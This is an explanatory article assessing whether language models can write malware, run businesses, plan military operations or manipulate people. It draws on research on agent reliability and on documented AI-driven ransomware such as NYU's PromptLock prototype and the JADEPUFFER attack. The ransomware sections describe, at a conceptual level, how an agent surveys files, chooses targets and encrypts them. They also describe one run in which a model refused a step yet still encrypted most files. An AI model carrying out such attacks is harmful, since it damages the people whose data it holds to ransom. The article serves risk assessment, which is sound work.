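# Whether a language model could design computer viruses, run companies, plan military operations or manipulate people

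## How a system trained to predict text comes to carry out tasks

A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. As the models improved at writing computer code and holding conversations, people began to ask whether they could also do things with larger consequences: write malware (harmful software, such as a virus), run a company, plan a military operation, or manipulate people, which means influencing them by deceit or through their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. The question is about competence, meaning what a model can reliably do when it attempts a task, rather than what its makers permit or what it tends to do.

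Whether a text predictor could do any of these things depends on how developers train it and what they connect it to. People often assume at first that it couldn't, because it produces only text.

### Training

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training text contains the actual next token, so a program can compute a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was 0.5, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

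To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. A model that predicts single tokens therefore determines how likely any whole passage is.

Developers call this first stage pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with over 100 expert advisers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developer Reflection pretrained a model on 23.8 trillion tokens of text.

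After pretraining alone, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may well continue with another question, because the web has many lists of questions. Developers correct this with instruction training, in which they train the model further on examples of requests and good responses. These examples now include actions as well as answers. *Motif 3* (2026), another developer's account of its model, describes training on complete records of tool use, from the problem through every intermediate step. The developers also looked for the decisions where failed attempts tended to go wrong, and added corrected versions to the training data.

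The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is correct. Reflection's developers ran over 100 million attempts in four weeks, on tasks that included software engineering, typing commands to a computer, web search and professional office work. They report that performance was still improving when they stopped this training, though they were judging their own product.

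### From text to action

Suppose a café owner wants 500 paper cups for under $60 and gives the job to an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Ordinary software called a scaffold supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold sends the model the owner's request and a list of commands it may use. The model outputs a line of text in the format of a search command. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then outputs a command to open a supplier's page, followed by a note that one firm charges $52 and another charges $48 but sells only by the thousand. The scaffold stores the note and retrieves it when needed. Finally, the model outputs an order command with a product number and a quantity, and the scaffold submits the order to the supplier and charges the owner's card.

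The model only produced text at each step, and the cups arrive because software outside the model treats some of that text as instructions. The same loop can carry out quite different work when it is connected to a company network or an email account instead of the shop's website. Claims about what "a language model" did are therefore often claims about a model plus its scaffold, and a better scaffold can change the result without any change to the model.

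Training a model to reason well does not by itself make it good at this loop. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares Qwen, a rival model, with the developers' own model, which had been trained on hard reasoning problems but not on records of tool use. After both received the same introductory training as agents, the developers' model did much worse on most agent tests. Adding records of tool use to its pretraining closed much of the gap. The comparison with Qwen is rough, since the two models surely differed in other ways. But the developers also compared their own base models with and without such records, and the one with them trained more stably under reinforcement learning and ended at a higher level.

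### The argument that it only predicts text

Spelled out, the sceptical argument runs like this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. Predicting the next token is therefore all that the model does.
3. Predicting text takes knowledge of which words follow which, and no knowledge of the things that the words describe.
4. Writing a virus, running a firm, planning an operation or manipulating a person takes knowledge of machines, markets, armies or people, and some means of acting on it.
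5. A language model therefore cannot do these things. It can only write text that looks like the work of someone who can.

A scaffold gives a language model the means to act, so doubts about whether it could carry out tasks depend mainly on two other claims, that the model only predicts text and that prediction needs no knowledge of the subject. People often treat these as one claim, but *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) distinguishes them. It argues that calling language models "stochastic parrots" is a claim about whether they grasp meaning, and that a mechanism could, at least in principle, predict words by using their meaning.

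An invoice lists amounts and then their total. A system that has learned only which words usually follow others can predict the currency sign, but on an invoice it has never seen, it can predict the digits reliably only by adding the amounts. Similarly, in a record of a computer session, the text after a command is whatever the machine printed in response. To predict such text with low error, a system needs something that functions as a model of arithmetic or of the machine.

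*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this. It considers tests that can tell a model's passages from real ones by looking at several tokens at once. Such a test easily catches a crude model that predicts each word from the two before it, because the model's four-word stretches often break the grammar. The paper proves that any test that catches a model in this way can be used to lower that model's next-token error. Training that keeps lowering the error therefore also removes flaws that only show over longer stretches. However, the theorem only guarantees that the output resembles the training text, and a passage can resemble expert writing and still be wrong.

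*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people were worse at guessing the next token than GPT-2-small, a small early model, even after an hour or two of practice. Yet people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Predicting well takes very broad knowledge because a predictor has to weigh every plausible continuation, whereas a writer needs to find only one. Skill at prediction is therefore not enough to show that a model can do a task, and that ability needs separate evidence.

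The other reply concerns training on outcomes. If the café's agent trains by reinforcement learning, an attempt that ends with the right cups under budget scores well, and one that ends with a convincing email but no order scores badly, even if the email reads as though a person wrote it. Grzankowski and colleagues make a philosophical version of this point by comparing two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its maker started refining it as one. WD-40, they argue, is still a water displacer because its maker never reworked it for the people who use it as a lubricant. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers refine them for answering and advising. The comparison settles how to classify language models, but not how well they perform.

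Every language model predicts tokens, whether it is weak or strong, so that description cannot be used to work out which models can do which tasks. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) gives a similar answer to the objection that models only predict tokens. In its experiment, three models trained in different ways behaved differently, and the description of the mechanism had not predicted how. A similar limit applies to the debate over "world models", systems that predict how a situation changes when something acts on it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that general intelligence requires abandoning token prediction for another design. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, replies that a language model already is a world model of a degenerate kind, whose states are sequences of tokens and whose only action is to append one more. Even if this is right,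 the definition does not establish how closely those sequences match what happens in a warehouse or on a battlefield.

The sceptical argument is partly right, because pretraining rewards plausible text and models still state falsehoods confidently. A business plan that reads well is no evidence that the model that wrote it could run a business. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly does not count a system as planning if it merely writes an excellent business plan on request. In his sense, planning requires the system to choose and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective.

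Long tasks are a further difficulty. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives a formal counterexample to support the informal suspicion that systems of this kind are badly suited to planning. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. It can still finish the task if it notices and repairs its mistakes, so recovery matters as much as accuracy. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed recovery from errors among the weak points of these systems and noted that a pop-up advertisement could derail a whole task. They reported that the best systems succeeded 50% of the time at software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put the task length at which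 a newer model succeeds 50% of the time at 16 hours or more, though that success rate is still too low for work such as running a payroll.

Outcome training also needs outcomes that can be scored millions of times. Code is suitable because it can be run against tests. Nobody can replay a company's year or a military campaign as easily, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how far progress will carry over to fields where data is scarce and performance is hard to assess.

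### Why people ask about these four tasks together

Writing about AI risk groups hacking, running businesses, war planning and persuasion together because each could give an AI system, or whoever controls one, power over others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists his six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Carlsmith, who draws on Bostrom, names scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and social persuasion or manipulation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test for. The list matches the four tasks well but not completely.

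| Task | Bostrom, as given in *Superintelligence 8* | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | Hacking, to steal money and hardware or escape control | Hacking | Cyber-offense |
| Running a company | Economic productivity | Business strategy | No entry; earning revenue appears under self-proliferation |
| Planning military operations | Strategizing; technology research, to create military force | Military strategy | No entry; nearest are long-horizon planning, political strategy and weapons acquisition |
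| Manipulating people | Social manipulation | Social persuasion/manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation |

The thresholds differ widely. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it far exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Carlsmith requires performance better than that of the best humans. Shevlane and colleagues consider capabilities that could contribute to extreme harm, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They expect the worst cases to combine several capabilities, some of which a human user or hired workers might supply. A model that writes a working virus or makes a profit selling snacks may meet none of these thresholds.

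The lists also explain why competence would matter, but they don't show that any system has it or that it would be enough. Carlsmith stresses that seeking power is very different from getting it, and that the usefulness of hacking skill depends on the defences in place at the time. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubts the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

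### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on the four tasks comes from benchmarks, simulations, field trials and incidents, and a result means something different in each.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a set way. It makes models easy to compare, but a model may have seen the questions in training, and work that passes can still need a good deal more done to it. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent whose code functioned but needed substantial human repair before it could be used in a real project. In a simulation, the system acts over many steps in an artificial setting that responds to it, such as a mock company network or a market with invented customers. The simulation is only as realistic as what its designers thought to include. In a field trial, organisers observe the system working with real customers, money or staff, but there are usually few runs, and people may step in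 to help. An incident happens outside any test, and investigators reconstruct it afterwards. It proves that something happened under real conditions but gives little indication of how often similar attempts fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that incidents involving agents are increasing.

Drawing conclusions about the real world from a test requires an argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which outlines how a developer might argue that its system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, treats test tasks as proxies and requires a separate explanation of why failure at them shows real inability. That explanation is hard to provide because performance changes with the wording of the request and the choice of examples. Although one success shows that a system can do something at least once, a failure may only mean that the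 testers set it up badly.

It also matters whether the model acts alone or helps a person. If the café owner reads the agent's shortlist and places the order herself, she can catch the supplier that sells only by the thousand, a check that is lost when the agent orders alone. For cyberattacks, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets separate warning thresholds, on separate benchmarks, for a model that helps an attacker ("uplift") and for one that attacks by itself ("autonomy"). Results from one mode are a poor guide to the other. According to the Singapore document, agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. A model that scores well alone may also be a poor assistant. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed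 the tools were making them faster.

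## The competences that each of the four tasks requires

The café owner's paper cups could fail to arrive for many reasons. The agent may not know that hot drinks need a thicker cup, it may enter the wrong product number, or it may have no working payment card. Not knowing about cups and mistyping an order are failures of competence, though of different kinds, while a missing card is not a failure of competence at all. The four tasks draw on six competences:

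1. Domain knowledge means knowing the facts and methods of a field, such as how an operating system controls access to files or how much milk a café uses in a week.
2. Carrying out steps with tools means turning a decision into commands, orders or messages that have the intended effect.
3. Checking one's own results means noticing an error, finding its cause and correcting it.
4. Staying consistent over long periods means keeping to the same facts, promises and aims for days or months.
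5. Modelling other people means predicting what they know, want and will do, including opponents who want the plan to fail.
6. Judging what matters means working out priorities from a vague goal, such as "make the café a success".

A model can be strong in one of these competences and weak in another. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models in which the most accurate one answered 94% of questions correctly but corrected only 16.7% of its own errors. GPT-3.5, an old model that answered 66% correctly, corrected 26.8%. This may be partly because a strong model's few remaining errors are the hard ones. Models that detected more of their errors also did not reliably correct more of them.

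### Access and willingness

Access means having the resources and permissions that a task needs, such as money, accounts, legal authority or a body. An agent that could choose a good site for a café still needs a person or a company to sign the lease. Willingness is whether the model attempts the task or refuses. Developers train models to refuse many requests for malware, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have written it. A model that agrees may write malware that doesn't work.

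Measuring a model's competence requires giving it the access it needs and getting past its refusals. Otherwise a failure could come from a lack of competence, a lack of access or a refusal. Access can also change during a task, since an agent that starts without a password may steal one by hacking or persuade an employee to hand it over.

### Writing malware

A program is text, so a fluent model comes close to producing a finished product. It can write code that looks right and an email that tempts someone to open the attachment. It can also test the code quickly, because a program runs or fails within seconds. The error message often points to the faulty line, which the model can then correct before trying again.

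Code that runs on its author's machine may fail on the victim's, which may run different software and have security tools that look for malware. An attacker targeting a whole network must also find out which machines are on it, keep track of what worked on each, and expect defenders to notice and respond.

Knowing about code is also different from using tools on it. *Less Is More* (2026) tested chatbots that answer questions about program code, a common task in security work. When the models chose their own tools, they sometimes picked one that returned a large and only partly relevant set of results, then drew wrong conclusions from it. In other runs they kept gathering background and never answered, or misread a correct result from a tool. The models were small by current standards, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

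### Running a company

A language model that writes fluently can produce a business plan, advertisements, job descriptions and polite emails to suppliers. Running the company also requires keeping enough stock and cash, setting prices, noticing when a delivery is short and remembering what was promised to whom. It also requires deciding what counts as success when higher prices would raise this month's profit but drive regular customers away.

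Companies get slow feedback on their decisions. A café that orders too much oat milk may not find out for three weeks, and by then the weather and a new competitor may also have affected its sales.

Running a large firm also involves a lot of contact with people. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard had the assistants of 27 chief executives record their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks for three months. The executives spent 61% of their working time face to face with others (Fortune, 2018), and the researchers concluded that "at its core their job is a face-to-face one". The executives averaged 37 meetings a week, which the researchers said they needed in order to give direction, win support and gather information (Associations Now, 2018).

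Some of the executives' work requires understanding other people, and some requires a body, which is a matter of access rather than competence. But the companies in the study had average revenues of $13.1 billion, and running a small shop involves far fewer meetings. The study also recorded what executives do, which may differ from what their companies need them to do.

### Planning a military operation

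Military planners compare courses of action, which are worked-out options for reaching the commander's aim with given forces. A language model can write one in the correct format, with phases, tasks and a confident statement of intent. Marine Corps University teaches that a course of action must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable from the alternatives, and complete. A reader can judge whether a plan is complete or differs from the others by reading it. Feasibility depends on fuel, distances, roads and the actual state of the units, so someone has to look these up and do the calculations.

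The plan must then meet criteria that the commander chooses. In a Marine Corps University training example, the commander uses experience and judgment to choose speed, risk, supply, political considerations, the enemy's main sources of strength and likely casualties. This choice directly requires judging what matters, since a plan that saves lives may be slower and another commander could reasonably prefer the faster one.

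Military planners must also account for the enemy's plans. Under Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, staff wargame each option against selected enemy options, playing out move and countermove to find weaknesses. The doctrine describes this as the most reliable way to judge a plan short of carrying it out. However, the staff also choose how the imagined enemy behaves, so the wargame can fail to reveal that they have misjudged the enemy.

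Many plans get no other test, because the operation never happens. If it does happen, the commander sees one outcome and never learns how the rejected options would have turned out. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early errors become more of a problem as planning continues, and says staff should seek out information aggressively. Under the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), leaders keep revising the plan as circumstances change, even after the order is issued, so a planner has to remember why each part was included.

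### Persuading and manipulating people

A persuasive message acts directly on its reader, so fluent writing contributes more to manipulating people than to running a company or planning a military operation. But a fluent message may not change a particular person's mind. The person may reply within seconds, but people sometimes agree just to end a conversation. No automatic check can establish whether a message worked, so researchers have to ask people what they believe before and after reading it, compare them with people who didn't receive it, or observe what they do afterwards.

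Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the word in this sense, which covers rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Rational persuasion works by offering relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation uses deceit and exploits people's weaknesses, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes it as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and people's autonomy.

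A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for two drugs and explains why one suits her better is using rational persuasion. The patient can examine the reasons and reject them. Gaslighting is a clear case of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives an example in which a man makes a woman doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his advice.

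Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by saying that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that patients agree more often when they hear this than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. The statement is true, and defenders point out that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The Encyclopedia replies that a passenger on a packed train can't avoid bumping into people, though that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. This reply defeats the excuse that some influence was inevitable, but it doesn't settle whether the surgeon's framing is manipulation.

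The dispute over what counts as manipulation persists because every simple definition misclassifies some cases. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging doesn't count, because everyone notices it. If it is any influence other than giving reasons, a graphic picture on a cigarette packet counts, although few people would call that manipulative. If it is trickery, peer pressure doesn't count. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

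Definitions that require intent are also awkward to apply to a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less demanding definition by the philosopher Michael Klenk, in which a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. That might cover a chatbot that a company trained only to raise sales, whether or not the chatbot intends anything.

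A measured change in belief is evidence of persuasion, but showing manipulation also requires evidence about the methods used to change the belief. Harm is a separate question, because even an honest argument can lead someone to a bad decision if important information is missing.

### The tasks compared

The table sets out what each task demands, regardless of how well any model meets the demand.

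| Competence | Writing and using malware | Running a company | Planning a military operation | Persuading or manipulating people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Programming, operating systems, security tools | Products, prices, suppliers, law | Forces, terrain, supply, doctrine | The subject and the listener's situation |
| Carrying out steps with tools | Essential: commands must work on the target | Essential: orders, payments, schedules | Moderate: maps, databases, calculations; the troops do the rest | Slight in one conversation, greater in a campaign |
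| Checking one's own results | Seconds for code; harder inside an unfamiliar network | Weeks, with other causes mixed in | Wargames and calculations; perhaps no real test | Only through what people report and do |
| Staying consistent over long periods | Slight for one program, greater for a network attack | Months or years of stock, cash and promises | Throughout planning and the operation | One conversation, or months for a relationship |
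| Modelling other people | Defenders, and users who might open a file | Customers, staff, suppliers, competitors | Essential: an enemy trying to defeat the plan | Essential: the listener |
| Judging what matters | Slight if the aim is precise | Great: profit against reputation and staff | Great: speed against risk and casualties | Moderate: finding the concern that holds someone back |

### Reliability over many steps

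Suppose a task has 32 steps, as one simulated attack on a company network does, and every step must succeed. If errors are independent and an agent gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p³², which is about 72% when p is 99% and about 19% when p is 95%. To complete the task four times in five, the agent needs to get about 99.3% of its steps right.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker whose agent succeeds 19% of the time has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A commander usually can't fight the same battle ten times. A shop can survive many bad purchases as long as none of them empties its bank account.

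The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work stays the same however far it has got. Work is measured by how long a person would need to do it. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The task length it completes 99% of the time would be about one seventieth of the length it completes half the time. If the 50% length is 16 hours, the 99% length is about 14 minutes.

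In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted curves in which the hazard rate can rise or fall. In the best fits, the rate fell for every model and fell more steeply for humans. A falling rate would make agents better at very long tasks, and worse at short ones, than a constant rate implies. But two curves that fit the data about equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, and Ord concluded that these lengths are "deeply uncertain".

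Ord mentioned a further problem in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing each step on half of its tasks and a constant 10% chance on the other half. It completes 38% of 32-step tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, it would complete 14% of 64-step tasks (38% squared), but it completes 26%, because nearly all of its successes come from the easier half. Its hazard rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

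*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates plotted against task length cannot distinguish these explanations, and proposes repeating each task instead. If the hazard rate is constant within tasks, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, since both involve two hours of risk. If two successes are more common than that, the rate may be rising within tasks. Zhao found this pattern for five leading models in one release of METR's data, which goes against Ord's revised view. The result depends on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and in a later release it varied with how METR had obtained the human times.

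A more direct method is to vary the length of the same kind of task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) did this with nine models and four artificial tasks, such as following a chain of hidden links. A constant failure rate per step fit best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. Yet in the long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, so the failure rate was not really constant. Most of the models date from 2024, and these accuracy figures are surely too low for current ones.

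### Recovery from errors

So far, we have counted every error as fatal. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, the chance that a step ends in an unrepaired error falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four in five of its errors therefore finishes a 32-step task about 72% of the time, the same as an agent that gets 99% right and repairs none.

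*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and office software and ran on models from 2025 and early 2026. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in one set of tasks, mostly on a computer desktop, and from 32.8% in a set of web tasks. If these rates applied to the agent that gets 95% of steps right, its chance of finishing 32 steps would rise from 19% to about 48% at the first rate or 33% at the second.

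Recovery usually took two or three steps, although one took 78. Agents finished 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every recorded error, 20.6% when they repaired none and 18.0% when they repaired only some, so partial recovery seems to have helped little. Easy tasks probably produce errors that are easier to repair, so recovery may not account for the whole difference. Newer models recovered more often. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. In a test with different tasks, *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only about 19% of its faulty steps.

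Errors also tend to come in clusters, which the formula p³² ignores. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a coding agent that ran on GPT-4 eventually got 90.5% of its edits to work, but only 57.2% after an edit had failed. A failed edit may confuse the agent, or it may just mean that this part of the code is hard.

Developers can also build error correction into the scaffold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into single steps and had a model answer each one repeatedly until one answer led the others by k votes. If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If p is 95% and the required lead is three votes, this probability is above 99.98%, and the chance of completing 32 steps without an error rises from 19% to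 over 99%.

Researchers built a system that completed more than a million steps without a mistake in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs. They assumed that the division into steps was given in advance, but nobody can specify the next million steps of running a company. The system also relied on voting, which fails when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, as could happen if a model has misunderstood what a customer or an enemy wants.

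Mistakes are hardest to recover from when they are hard to notice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined records of failed attempts and found that agents had become much better at adapting to mistakes, but still struggled without clear feedback or when they had to seek out information themselves. Those agents are old now, but the difficulty comes partly from the task. An agent that orders too much milk may repeat the order twice before the first cartons expire, and one that misjudges an enemy may see no sign of the mistake until the fighting starts.

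## Ransomware whose code a language model writes as it runs

A model gets feedback faster from writing code than from running a shop or fighting a battle, so if models are competent at any of the four tasks, it should show early in malware. Strictly, a virus is a program that copies itself into other programs and runs when they run, though people often use the word for any harmful program. A worm also copies itself, but it is a complete program and spreads between computers without needing a host program. Ransomware steals a victim's files, or encrypts them so that only someone with the key can read them, and then demands money. Ransomware can also be a virus or a worm, since those terms describe only how a program spreads. WannaCry, which hit computers around the world in 2017, was a worm that carried ransomware.

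Reports of AI malware often treat three different achievements as one. Writing a known kind of malware is the easiest, because a model can learn from plenty of published code and analysis. Finding a new weakness in software is harder, because it means discovering something the software's makers missed, and no published answer exists. Making a program spread and survive is also harder, because it has to keep working on unfamiliar machines while defenders try to block it.

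### The New York University prototype

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at New York University that contained plain-English instructions instead of the finished code of ordinary ransomware. During an attack, it sent these instructions to a language model and ran the code that came back. The researchers wanted to learn whether a model could complete such an attack from start to finish without a person's help, how well it would choose targets and cope with failures, and what traces it would leave for defenders to find.

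The attack had four stages. First, the model surveyed the machine and listed its files. Second, it picked out the files that looked sensitive and tried to read them. Third, it chose whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files and wrote code to do it. Fourth, it wrote a ransom note that mentioned the victim's documents. When a piece of code failed, the model received the results and could try again.

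The team used two models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. Both are small compared with the leading commercial models. The test machines were a personal computer, a company server and a small computer that stood in for an industrial controller, which runs factory equipment. The researchers prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files for each machine. Ten files in each set were sensitive, such as tax returns, passwords or safety settings.

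| Test machine | Sensitive files found: smaller model | Sensitive files found: larger model | Chosen files successfully attacked: smaller model | Chosen files successfully attacked: larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 78% | 83% | 86% | 91% |
| Company server | 72% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| Industrial controller | 38% | 48% | 93% | 100% |
| All three | 63% | 69% | 90% | 96% |

Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper, reported that the models identified 63–96% of the sensitive content. That range seems to combine two different measures. The models found 63% and 69% of the sensitive files, and successfully attacked 90% and 96% of the files on their own target lists. If they were as reliable with sensitive files as with the other files on those lists, they successfully attacked about 57% and 66% of the sensitive files. The 63% and 69% figures slightly overstate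 the models' ability to identify sensitive files, because they don't account for files wrongly flagged as sensitive. A model that flagged every file would score 100%.

The models did worst on the controller, probably because they lacked domain knowledge. A file called "tax return" is obviously private, but a factory's configuration file may matter a great deal without looking like a secret. The researchers suggest that a model would have to examine the file's contents to tell whether it matters.

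Their scores for whole stages are harder to trust. They scored the larger model as choosing targets successfully in every run on the controller. That score was supposed to require finding all ten sensitive files, but the model found fewer than half of them there.

Model size made the biggest difference in writing the encryption. The larger model always got it right, but the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its code otherwise worked. Raz and colleagues say that an attacker could allow for most of these mistakes, but that in rare cases nobody could have recovered the files. Victims would have little reason to pay a gang that had failed to restore earlier victims' files.

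The larger model also refused more often. It was capable of writing code to open the sensitive files but frequently declined, so that step succeeded in only 10–40% of its runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90–100% for the smaller model. These refusals didn't stop the attack. In one run recorded in detail, the larger model refused to open the files and then encrypted nine of the ten. That run showed few of the usual signs of ransomware, such as a burst of disk activity, but any program that touches only nine files leaves little trace.

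The researchers divided the attack into stages, wrote the instructions for each and gave the model three kinds of harm to choose from. The instructions for encryption included an outline of the algorithm. The researchers assumed that the machine was already infected, and they left out evading security software, negotiating and collecting payment. They also left out spreading to other machines, so the prototype was neither a virus nor a worm. It shows that a small model can write working parts for a known kind of malware when experts have designed the overall program.

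The security firm ESET (2025) found samples of the prototype on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It named them PromptLock and announced the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and thought it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. CyberScoop reported that ESET knew nothing about the code's origin except that somebody in the United States had uploaded it. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days after the announcement that the code came from the university's laboratory. The university added that such attacks would need no coding knowledge. That could be true for somebody using the finished program, but building it certainly required coding knowledge.

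### Malware in criminal and state use

Malware containing instructions for a language model existed before PromptLock. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported one such program, LAMEHUG, in July 2025, and researchers at the security group Cisco Talos consider it the earliest known example in real use, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that changes its behaviour as it runs.

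The closest real counterpart to the NYU prototype is an attack by JADEPUFFER, as the security firm Sysdig named the attacker in July 2026. Paganini (2026) reported in *JADEPUFFER* that Sysdig considers the attack the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out from start to finish. According to the consultancy Ankura (2026), an agent broke into one server through a publicly known flaw and moved on to a second, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent fixed the problem within seconds.

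Sources disagree about how independent the agent was. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) reports that an analyst at the security firm Expel thought a human operator was still directing the model, and that this operator looked unskilled. The attacker had stored no decryption keys, so paying would not have brought the data back. Scholes also reports that the attacker gave no bitcoin address for payment, although Ankura says the note contained one. Either way, JADEPUFFER did real damage but was badly set up to keep collecting ransoms. The smaller NYU model had a similar limitation, in that it could encrypt files but not do it correctly.

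State-linked groups use models too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that contained code written by a language model. Google linked them to suspected Russian operations against Ukrainian organisations. Attackers most commonly used models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

Some of the more striking finds may never have worked. CLOSEDQUORUM, which Cisco Talos described in September 2026, uses the votes of four commercial models to choose its next action. Like the NYU models, they can only choose from a short list fixed by the program's author. The copy that Talos examined had dummy account keys, and Talos never saw it run against a live target.

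It's also hard to know how much malware models have written. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), the analyst Lindsay Kaye says that scripts from a model tend to have tidy comments, good spelling and sometimes emojis. But much of this evidence disappears when a programmer turns the code into a finished application. To her knowledge, Kaye had not taken apart any malware written entirely by AI in her current job, though she mentions that another firm disclosed roughly such a case, VoidLink. Analysts could easily miss AI-written code that somebody had cleaned up, so a count of known cases is probably too low.

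### How much was new

Most of the malware in these reports does familiar things, and the clearest change is how quickly attackers can produce it. In the advertising fraud that Kaye studies, a campaign once involved tens of fake apps and now involves hundreds. Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* reports the security company Kaspersky's finding that models can write substantial portions of malicious programs, which cuts the time and cost of making them. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a credential-theft campaign that Google's investigators examined. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out the whole operation in under six hours, and compromised thousands of credentials.

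Another bulletin from Ankura (2026) describes two break-ins in which attackers used AI. In one, the attacker went from first entry to broad control of a large cloud system in about 72 hours. Neither attacker used new malware or a previously unknown flaw.

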